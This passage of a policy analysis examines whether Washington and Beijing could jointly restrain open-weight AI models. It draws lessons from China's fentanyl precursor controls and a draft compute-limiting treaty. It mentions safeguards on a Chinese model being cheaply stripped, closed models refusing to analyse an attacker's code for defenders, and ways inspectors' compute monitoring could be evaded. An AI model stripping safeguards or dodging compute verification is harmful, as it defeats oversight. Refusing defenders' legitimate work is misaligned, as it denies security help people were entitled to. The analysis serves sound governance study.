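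Governments can also prosecute misuse and help victims. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model (House Homeland Security Committee). In such cases, the attacker, the developer and the victims may be in three different countries. Washington and Beijing could trace payments, share server records and prosecute people in their own territory, but have no extradition treaty with each other. Prosecution also comes after the damage, although it may deter people who have something to lose.

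### The House chairs' report

In their report of 20 November 2026, the two committee chairs, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed procurement bans as the main restriction. Their investigation had begun in April with letters to companies that use Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), it also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

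The chairs compare these models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect the problem to be worse with AI models, because they are harder to locate than radios on towers.

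The chairs' twelve recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A related bill already in Congress, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models without special approval (MeriTalk). Another would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

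A procurement ban can work because the government chooses its own suppliers, and a contractor that lies about its software risks losing the contract. A bill of materials would help with another of the five links between a promise and a developer, because officials would know where some of the models are. But a ban would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer service or affect criminals who use the models.

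It would also do little for an agreement with China. The chairs mostly worry about dependence on Beijing and hidden flaws in Chinese models. An American open model with the same hacking ability would address both concerns but add to the supply of dangerous weights. The chairs also recognise the danger of misuse and warn that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3. But of the remedies above, only the restriction on critical infrastructure might make an attack less harmful, and only if the attack exploited a weakness in the model itself.

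### American law on published weights

If the US government wanted to stop an American developer from publishing weights, it would probably use export controls, since posting a file online also makes it available abroad. But the Commerce Department's export rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain without restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not on published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

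The department could narrow its own exemption, but the limits in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be harder to avoid. In that law, Congress barred the president, with some exceptions, from using emergency powers to regulate trade in "informational materials". TikTok and some of its users relied on that provision in 2020, when courts blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the app. A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too.

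The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a further obstacle. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to post strong encryption software online. Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the rule, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court accepted that national security might sometimes justify restricting code.

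Weights are a harder case than source code, and the law on them is unsettled. A programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody learns by reading 2.8 trillion numbers, so a judge might regard weights as closer to a machine than to an essay. A narrow law, such as one covering only models with a proven ability to help make biological weapons, would have a better chance in court than a general ban on publication.

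Different arguments apply to K3, because a foreign company published it. Moonshot, operating in Beijing, has no free-speech rights under the American Constitution, but Americans have some right to receive what foreigners publish. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. In 2025, however, the Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok, mainly because the app collected data on Americans that China might obtain. That reasoning would not easily extend to a copy of K3 on an American server, which need not send anything to China.

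Even a lawful ban might have little effect. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating it there. The department did not penalise people who kept using the software. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working.

### Whom withholding delays

Arguments for keeping a model closed usually assume that this buys time. Commey asks whose time it buys. In his model, a laboratory has an AI system that helps both attackers and defenders, and it can choose among four policies:

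- keep the system behind its own controlled service
- give selected defenders an early copy and publish the weights later
- publish the weights at once with safeguards
- publish them at once with few restrictions

Three groups care about the choice. If the laboratory withholds its system, sophisticated adversaries, such as state hackers, might look for a substitute by stealing the weights, copying the system by distillation, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a rival's release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, can look for substitutes too, but they usually have less money and more scruples. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

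Each of the first two groups finds a substitute at a yearly rate λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of finding one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table is based on these formulas over one year, and on the assumption that opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute.

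| Group | Average wait if the laboratory withholds | Chance of a substitute after one year | Increase from immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

On these numbers, withholding the system keeps it from defenders about four and a half months longer than from sophisticated adversaries. The main result is that restriction gives those adversaries an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If defenders are faster, restriction gives them the advantage. For example, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, immediate release increases the adversaries' chances of access by nearly four times as much as the defenders'.

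The result does not show that the laboratory should publish, because opportunistic attackers gain the most from release and nobody can reverse it. When Commey includes these drawbacks and the benefits of wide use and of many defenders working independently, the best policy at his starting values is to give selected defenders the system about 1.7 years before everyone else. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, and both do better than permanent restriction. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards is best in 44 per cent, the head start for defenders in 31 per cent, permanent restriction in 18 per cent and release with few restrictions in 7 per cent.

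These percentages depend heavily on which assumptions are included, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range, permanent restriction is best in 32 per cent of cases. Nobody has measured the rates for K3, so the model cannot show whether Moonshot was right to publish it.

Commey's formula suggests that a two-week head start helps defenders little. At his starting values, a selected defender takes almost five months on average to turn early access into working protection, and has only about a 9 per cent chance of finishing within two weeks and before a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute. Zhipu's delay gave its partners time to test GLM-5.3, but probably not enough time for most organisations to protect themselves against it.

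### The case for openness

Defenders need open models because closed ones sometimes refuse their requests. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the intrusion into its systems after commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's code. Foerster adds that academics who study offensive hacking struggle to get special access from closed developers.

But defenders may not need everyone else to have the model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Commey suggests that hospitals or power companies could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that developers could offer an emergency mode to identified responders. These options depend on someone choosing the recipients well, and a volunteer in Brazil who maintains a small but widely used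 piece of software might never be chosen.

Open models also reduce customers' dependence on a few suppliers and are often cheaper. AISI estimates that, at list prices, a long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although Opus got further. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to leaving the most powerful systems in a few companies' hands. Dean Ball of OpenAI, by contrast, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

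Commey points out that a closed developer profits from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, while an open developer can win market share and leave others to bear the harm from misuse. Developers can also become less open over time. K3 requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which its predecessor, K2, did not, and a developer that has attracted enough users can keep its next model closed.

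The last argument is that restriction only moves development and use elsewhere. Stoica doubts that limits on American developers would stop malicious people in other countries from getting comparable abilities. Gomes adds that people denied open models will turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where officials see even less. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models would also become more dependent on those that can. Much of Gomes's evidence concerns restrictions on chips, including a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, so it supports the claim about models mainly by analogy.

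The argument is strong when one country acts alone, but much weaker if the United States and China act together. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's largest AI computing clusters and China has about 15 per cent. If both governments kept their developers from publishing the most dangerous models, a developer that wanted to move would find few other countries with enough computing power. For now, both governments encourage open release. American policy has supported open-weight models since 2025, and Beijing's draft export controls would license them automatically.

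## China's promises on fentanyl and its chemical firms

To keep dangerous open-weight models off the internet, Washington and Beijing would have to restrain private companies whose products easily cross borders. China has been making similar promises about fentanyl to the United States since 2018.

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use as a painkiller and traffickers sell in powders and counterfeit pills. Traffickers make it from chemicals called precursors, some of which also go into medicines, pesticides or plastics. Overdoses involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, killed 77,695 people in the United States in the year to June 2023, the worst on record, and about 37,393 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). China sells more chemicals than any other country, through thousands of firms. Xi could therefore keep a promise about fentanyl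 only if many small exporters changed what they sold.

### The 2019 ban on finished fentanyl

In 2016 and 2017, 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments came from China. Buyers ordered it online and sellers sent it by mail. China had already banned some versions of the drug, but only one at a time, so a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell a new version legally. The international body that monitors drug treaties now counts 183 fentanyl-related substances with no known legitimate use, and laboratories could make thousands.

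On 1 December 2018, Trump and Xi had dinner in Buenos Aires after a G20 summit. The White House announced that Xi had agreed to make fentanyl a controlled substance, so that people who sold it to Americans would face China's maximum penalty. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the agreement more vaguely, as closer cooperation on law enforcement and drugs, according to Caixin Global's *Xi Pledges to Control Drug That Killed 29,000 Americans Last Year* (2018).

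China settled the ambiguity on 1 April 2019, when three government bodies announced a ban on all fentanyl-related substances, effective from 1 May. In her testimony to Congress, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) explains that the ban defined these substances by their chemical structure instead of naming each one. Chemists could no longer evade it by making a small change to the molecule.

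China got its firms to comply with its promise on finished fentanyl. The ban was precise, ministries could issue it without a vote, and sellers risked severe punishment. American officials could also check whether it was working by opening parcels. In March 2025 the State Department reported that almost no fentanyl had come directly from China since the ban.

The promise probably caused most of this change. Mexican production was already growing, and a 2018 American law made it harder to mail drugs from abroad by requiring advance electronic data on parcels. Both would have reduced direct shipments somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain why those shipments nearly ended just as China's ban took effect.

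The evidence on prosecutions is weaker. In November 2019 a court in Hebei province sentenced nine people for trafficking fentanyl, and the White House drug policy office, ONDCP, presented this as China following through on Xi's pledge. But Chinese police had broken up the ring in 2017 on an American tip, a year before the pledge.

### From fentanyl to its ingredients

Chinese suppliers switched to selling precursors, mostly to criminal groups in Mexico that made the fentanyl themselves. Mexico replaced China as the main source of illicit fentanyl in the United States from about 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Mexico’s Role* (2025).

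American deaths from synthetic opioids almost doubled between 2019 and 2021. US Customs and Border Protection seized about 2,800 pounds of fentanyl in fiscal year 2019 and about 27,000 pounds in 2023, mostly at the Mexican border. Better searching may explain some of that increase, but given the rise in deaths, the supply had almost certainly recovered. The ban may still have helped for a while. Nepal News' *US-China fentanyl cooperation yields benefits* (2025) reports research from the Peterson Institute for International Economics that associated the ban with roughly 25 per cent fewer overdose deaths over a limited period.

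China had largely kept its promise, but the promise covered only fentanyl itself and not the supply chain behind it. The weakness at this stage was therefore in the commitment, which was clear enough to enforce but too narrow to achieve its purpose, much like the whaling quotas that Chayes and Chayes describe.

Extending the commitment to precursors was harder than banning fentanyl. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to mail fentanyl to a stranger abroad, but a shipment of an industrial chemical might be going to a paint factory. Liu describes suppliers that operate like ordinary exporters, with websites, sales staff and payment accounts. If regulators control one precursor, a supplier can instead sell an ingredient for making that precursor, and the ingredient may have even more legal uses.

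### Suspension and return

In August 2022, China suspended drug cooperation with the United States in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. Felbab-Brown and Dews (2024), in *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, say there had been no law enforcement cooperation for more than two years before it resumed in 2023, which would mean it had stopped before the formal suspension.

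Biden and Xi announced at Woodside on 15 November 2023 that their countries would resume counternarcotics cooperation. A working group met in Beijing the following January, and the Chinese government says the two sides have since exchanged information more than a hundred times. In November 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against Hubei Aoks, a chemical company, over fentanyl precursors and another drug. China's Ministry of Public Security told the prosecutors that it had made its own arrests and dissolved the company.

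How quickly China controlled new precursors also changed. The United Nations has listed seven fentanyl precursors in three batches, and its members are supposed to control each batch at home. The dates below come partly from Liu and partly from the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2024).

| Precursors | UN listing | Chinese control in force | Delay | US–China drug cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
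| First two | 2017 | 2018 | About a year | Active |
| Next three | March 2022 | September 2024 | 30 months | Suspended for 15 of the 30 months |
| Last two | March 2024 | July 2025 | 16 months | Active |

China took longest to act on the batch that coincided with the suspension of cooperation. Three batches are too few to prove that politics caused the delay, especially since China waited almost ten months after cooperation resumed. But all seven listings created the same legal duty, so a lack of legal obligation cannot explain the longer delay.

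During the suspension, Chinese firms could legally sell three precursors that the UN had already listed, so Chinese officials had no specific control to enforce. Those officials also knew less about suppliers, because American investigators are often the first to learn of a Chinese supplier, when they arrest its customers. The United States then reduced its ability to help by closing the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024, just as cooperation was recovering.

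The new controls seem to have had some effect. According to the DEA, some Chinese companies may now hesitate to export controlled precursors, and many fentanyl cooks in Mexico may be struggling to get key ingredients.

### Whether Chinese controls reduced deaths

American deaths from fentanyl began to fall sharply in mid-2023. If Chinese restrictions caused the fall, they saved tens of thousands of lives and are among the most valuable results of US–Chinese cooperation.

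Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that fentanyl became scarcer. They combined American and Canadian government data with Reddit posts about shortages. The fentanyl content of powder the DEA tested fell from about 25 per cent to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. Overdose deaths fell in both countries despite their quite different drug policies, so a shared supply problem is a natural explanation. Maryland Today's *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* gives restrictions on precursors in China as the most likely cause.

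*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) tested this against an earlier period, July 2022 to September 2023, when purity doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. If purity drove deaths, the death rate should have risen. Instead, the monthly rate fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South, and rose only in the West, by 9 per cent.

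Purity and deaths did fall together over the following year, but many things changed together after the pandemic. Dasgupta and colleagues compared deaths with consumer price inflation, which cannot cause an overdose, and found a raw correlation of 0.63, higher than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. The purity figures are also unreliable, because in 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily focused on large wholesale samples, which tend to be purer.

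*Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* used a different measure of supply, fentanyl's share of drug seizures. That share fell from 28.8 to 23.2 per cent between early 2022 and late 2024, which was associated with about 9 per cent of the fall in deaths. These findings don't rule out a supply shock, since a national purity figure is a crude measure of what people in hundreds of cities were buying, but they make it unsafe to credit China with most of the decline in deaths.

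The Woodside agreement also came too late to have started the supposed shortage, which began about six months before Biden and Xi met and more than a year before China controlled the next three precursors. Chinese officials may have quietly tightened enforcement during the suspension, or suppliers may have become nervous after American indictments in June 2023. The agreement could still have prolonged the shortage.

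### The 2025 deal and the longer lists

Trump took a different approach when he returned to office, and by March 2025 he had put a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl. After meeting Xi in South Korea that October, he agreed to halve it, and China agreed to "halt the flow" of precursors into the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The Congressional Research Service quotes a fuller version, in which China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of others "to all destinations in the world".

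In November 2025 China began to require permits for exporting 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. It added three more in May 2026, shortly after Trump's visit to Beijing, and another two on 22 September, the day before Xi arrived in the United States. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) reports that exporters don't need a permit to send these 18 chemicals to most other countries. A company that could not get a permit for Mexico could apparently ship to a buyer in Guatemala, who could send the chemical north by road. The permit rule falls short of the American version of the promise, though China's separate controls on the UN-listed precursors may cover part of the difference.

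China kept adding chemicals after the US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff in February 2026, so the tariff cannot be the only reason it cooperated. Each addition still came around the time of a meeting between the two countries' leaders.

The Chinese government also publicised two criminal cases in 2026. In August a court in Wuhan sentenced a father and son to six years and five and a half years in prison for organising the sale of 123 batches of controlled stimulants. The DEA had reported the case to China in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Total sales were 1.69 million yuan, or under $2,000 a batch, which suggests how small the suppliers can be.

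The other case moved faster. American officials passed on information about two Chinese suspects in early May, and by mid-August police had arrested 21 people and seized chemicals that were not on China's controlled list (Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026)). This was progress, because the State Department had complained that China often failed to act against companies selling such chemicals. But as Xinhua describes them, neither case concerned fentanyl. The second involved synthetic cannabinoids that dealers supplied to American prisoners.

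Liu would judge China by refused export licences, customs seizures, prosecutions, closed firms, deleted online listings and blocked payments. There is little public evidence on these, and China's record consists mostly of rules. Of the things China needs to keep its promises, legal authority is now the strongest. The weakest is either the government's knowledge of what small exporters do or its willingness to punish them, and outsiders cannot tell which without enforcement figures.

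Substitution has also spread to other drugs. Nitazenes are synthetic opioids structurally unrelated to fentanyl, so the 2019 ban did not cover them. After China banned them as a group in July 2025, fewer fatal overdoses involved nitazenes and more involved another opioid, cychlorphine, according to a laboratory alert cited in Beecher Local's *DEA warns fentanyl mixtures overwhelming overdose reversal drug* (2026). China has since banned cychlorphine's chemical family too.

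### Complicity, weakness or bargaining

Some American investigators think Beijing helps the fentanyl trade. In April 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused Beijing of subsidising fentanyl exports, partly through tax rebates (*China is subsidising global fentanyl supply, says report by US congressional panel*, The Star, 2024). Congressional investigators also found that a Chinese prison had owned a chemical company for at least eight years. According to ProPublica, the company was the hub of a group of firms that sold fentanyl products to Americans and boasted that every shipment would clear customs.

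The State Department, however, says it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drugs to the United States. A rebate or a prison's side business can continue after a national ban because nobody in Beijing checks, or because local officials profit. Either would still be an embarrassing failure of domestic control, because the state owned the company.

Beijing replies that it has some of the world's strictest drug laws and that the real problem is American demand. It also says that Trump's tariffs "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation. The argument about demand is partly right, because a country with fewer addicted people would buy less fentanyl, but it does not explain why China took 30 months to control three chemicals.

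Brookings' *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* better explains the timing. It argues that China makes law enforcement cooperation depend on its wider relations with other countries and uses that cooperation as leverage. This fits the suspension over Taiwan and the new lists around each summit. Fentanyl mostly kills people outside China, so Beijing has less reason of its own to control the chemicals and more reason to treat enforcement as a favour it can withdraw.

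Bargaining explains the timing of Beijing's rules better than their effectiveness. Even a fully committed government would struggle to monitor every exporter, and the DEA tip that led to the Wuhan sentences shows that Chinese police sometimes need foreigners to tell them what Chinese companies are selling.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Substitution is the main reason to expect similar trouble with AI. If a rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, some developers would stop just below that number, and some users would switch to models the rule did not cover. If both governments restricted a few named models, the restrictions would become outdated as quickly as China's early lists of fentanyl variants.

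One possible remedy is to define the whole dangerous class, as the 2019 ban did. For AI, that would mean regulating any model that can, for example, guide an amateur through making a pathogen, whatever the model's size or name. But a chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether the ban covers it, and there is no such quick check for what a model can do. The 2019 ban also did not cover nitazenes, which are a different class of opioids.

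Physical goods are easier to control than model weights. Traffickers need a new delivery of precursors for every batch, so a rule adopted years late can still cut the supply, and each shipment gives customs officers another chance to intercept the chemicals. Because model weights need to leak only once, the comparison with fentanyl works better for things that developers and users must keep buying, such as chips, rented computing power and access to closed models.

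Frontier AI developers are also few and well known. Beijing could summon the heads of its leading laboratories to one meeting, which it could never do with its chemical exporters. It would know which laboratories to give orders to and could quickly see which had disobeyed. It would not have this advantage with downstream users, who, like the small chemical brokers, are numerous, hard to identify and often abroad.

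Beijing also has different motives for restraining AI developers than for restraining chemical firms, some weaker and some stronger. DeepSeek and Alibaba matter far more to China's economic plans than a family firm selling stimulants does, so the government would give up more by restraining them. But an AI system that attacked banks or helped terrorists could harm China as easily as the United States, so Beijing might enforce a rule for its own protection and keep enforcing it even after a quarrel with Washington over Taiwan.

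The United States could check the promise about finished fentanyl at its own airports and post offices, without Chinese permission. It can likewise test an open-weight Chinese model, but only after the developer releases it. Border searches would not reveal whether a Chinese laboratory had tested a model before using it internally or had lost control of one.

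## A draft treaty that would oblige states to control developers

A government needs on-site inspectors, or some substitute for them, to find out what a foreign laboratory does before it releases a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would send in inspectors and oblige each member state to stop companies in its territory from training more powerful models. The United States and China have so far agreed to nothing close to this.

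Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of building AI far smarter than people. They want to halt progress towards such "artificial superintelligence" until someone knows how to make it safe, which could take decades. Many specialists reject the premise that extinction is likely, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for a halt. But their draft also lists, in unusual detail, what two governments would have to do to control their developers, whatever their reason for doing so.

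### The limits on training and chips

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is about a thousandth of the size of the largest runs today, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those older models but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ operations. A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, who would first check the developer's code against a list of permitted techniques. Runs below 10²² operations would need no approval.

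An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under it would employ specialists and could propose new limits.

To prevent secret training, the treaty would also regulate chips. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days.

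Suppose someone owns exactly 16 H100s and so has nothing to declare. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, which gives the cluster about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Dividing each limit by that speed gives the time the owner would need to reach that limit.

| Limit | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for a new training run | 10²² | 7.3 days |
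| Ban on further training of an older model | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Ban on a new training run | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

The main ban would therefore work fairly well, since few people would run half a million dollars' worth of chips for two years to train a model below today's frontier. The limit on further training is weaker, because the same owner could exceed it in ten weeks. The memory limit helps with the largest open-weight models, since sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes and Kimi K3 needs 1,560, but the much smaller GLM-5.3 would probably fit. Ten such owners could also link their clusters and reach the main limit in 73 days. The treaty forbids this, but enforcement would depend on someone detecting it.

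Better algorithms would weaken all three limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, the 16 chips could match the two-year run in 81 days. The treaty would therefore also restrict research, including work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

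### The steps that need domestic law

Almost every important article requires a state to make private people do something. Article IX requires governments to pass or amend laws that let them penalise forbidden research, and the other articles would need legislation too.

| Article | What it requires | Domestic law it would need |
|---|---|---|
| IV, training | A ban above 10²⁴ operations; reports and approval above 10²² | A licensing law with penalties |
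| V, chip clusters | A register, and the transfer of small clusters to monitored sites | Compulsory reporting, and power to move private property |
| VI, chip production | Tracking of each AI chip from factory to data centre | Export controls, plus new rules on sales at home |
| VII, chip use | Continuous monitoring at declared sites | A right of entry for foreign inspectors |
| VIII and IX, research | A ban on some research, and an agency to enforce it | Penalties for researchers, and a legal basis for the agency |
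| X, whistleblowers and inspections | Protection and asylum for informants; access to suspected sites within 24 hours | Changes to employment, contract, immigration and search law |

In the United States, the government might have to compensate owners whose chips it moved, and researchers would challenge a ban on publishing under the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues point to the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. That law's constitutionality is unresolved, because the government dropped the best-known case under it, against a magazine in 1979, before the Supreme Court could rule.

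China could pass the laws faster, but it would have to let American officials veto training runs in Hangzhou. Neither government has an obvious agency for the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute on frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding whether to release them. It finds a similar problem in China.

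Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might build up to the treaty in stages. In the first, the two leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second adds secure lines between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of major training runs. In the third, the two governments negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth the treaty takes effect. The last two stages cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

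The incident channel belongs to the second stage, although the two countries have not made the first stage's promise on cyberattacks. Domestic law also starts to matter in the second stage, because Washington cannot reliably notify Beijing of a training run that the developer has no duty to report.

### Why chips are the proposed point of control

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so their draft treaty would limit computing power instead.

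The equipment also comes from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

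The United States already uses this bottleneck, but to hold China back rather than to check compliance with a shared rule. It began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a successor to the H100. Chris McGuire, the former official who favours limits on China's AI, called this a "transformational moment", according to Carnegie Endowment. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, expects American policy to settle between using the controls to bargain and enforcing them strictly.

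This history supports the case for controlling chips, because Washington can decide where large numbers of them go. It also shows that this control is limited. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and China is developing its own chip industry. Each H200 that Nvidia sells is also another chip that the parties to a future treaty would have to find.

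### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers declare their computing truthfully, and that nobody is doing a lot of computing without declaring it. The paper proposes six methods, or "layers", each of which could in principle be enough alone. Together, they would compensate for one another's failures.

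| Layer | How it works | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Basic versions are common; a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared task | Unproven |
| Sensors | Power meters show how hard the chips worked, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared tasks | Unproven |
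| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Usable now; depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | In use; hard for a third country to check |

The methods that depend on people could start soon, while the technical ones still need research. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately, but that most other methods would take years to develop. One exception is slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, there might be fast links within a group of 128 chips but a slow link to everything else, so the group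 could be used to answer users' questions but not efficiently as part of a large training run.

Rerunning tasks would be difficult. Developers will not give their code to a rival country, so inspectors would need a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The results would also have to be precise, because an error of less than 3 per cent could hide a violation. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s operates for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator accounts for 7 million and says the chips were idle or under repair for the rest. At the speed assumed above, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours are enough for about 7 × 10²³ operations, or seven times the limit on further training of an older model.

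The treaty calls for continuous monitoring rather than occasional visits because a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the limit for new models in under three hours.

The treaty covers much smaller clusters than most of this research addresses. Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of chips for months, while the treaty requires governments to find every cluster of more than 16 chips. Intelligence agencies can probably locate a site with 10,000 chips from its size and electricity use, but Scher and colleagues think the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips. Their own timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although Article V gives governments 120 days.

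The draft may also be becoming outdated. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it was clear that existing models could speed up AI research much. If models can do that, inspectors must also monitor how people use them, which is much harder. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned that companies might soon automate AI research.

### What a state owes when its companies break the promise

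International law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the state's own. If a Chinese laboratory secretly exceeded the training limit, lawyers would ask whether China's government had met its duty of due diligence, which means doing enough to prevent such a violation.

The International Court of Justice applied an early version of the principle in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pollution, the court said due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including against private companies. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea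 interpreted a treaty duty to "ensure" that seabed mining companies follow the rules. It said states must make the best possible efforts but need not guarantee the result, and that riskier activities call for more effort.

A state with weak domestic control therefore has only a limited defence. If a company fooled a government that had passed a licensing law, hired inspectors and investigated warnings, the government might still have met its duty. But if it had done none of this, it could not blame its legislature, because a state may not use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. In *Medellín*, for example, the United States still broke its obligation to Mexico even though US courts could not enforce that obligation.

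A due diligence standard suits pollution because, after a failure, a state can pay compensation and improve its enforcement. It suits the draft treaty less well because Scher and colleagues think that a single failure could kill everyone.

Some weapons treaties explicitly require member states to control private actors. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons in its territory. The article sets no deadline, and the convention has no inspectors. The United States joined in 1975 but did not enact a specific criminal ban until 1990.

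Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more demanding. Each state must make it a crime for people and companies to do what the convention forbids states to do, apply that law to its citizens abroad, appoint a national authority, and report these steps to the organisation that oversees the convention. Yet dozens of members lacked some of the required laws more than twenty years after the convention took effect. Congress passed the American law in 1998, a year after the Senate approved the convention, but weakened the convention by letting the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Congress could easily add a similar exception to the draft treaty's rule that inspectors get access to a suspected site within 24 hours.

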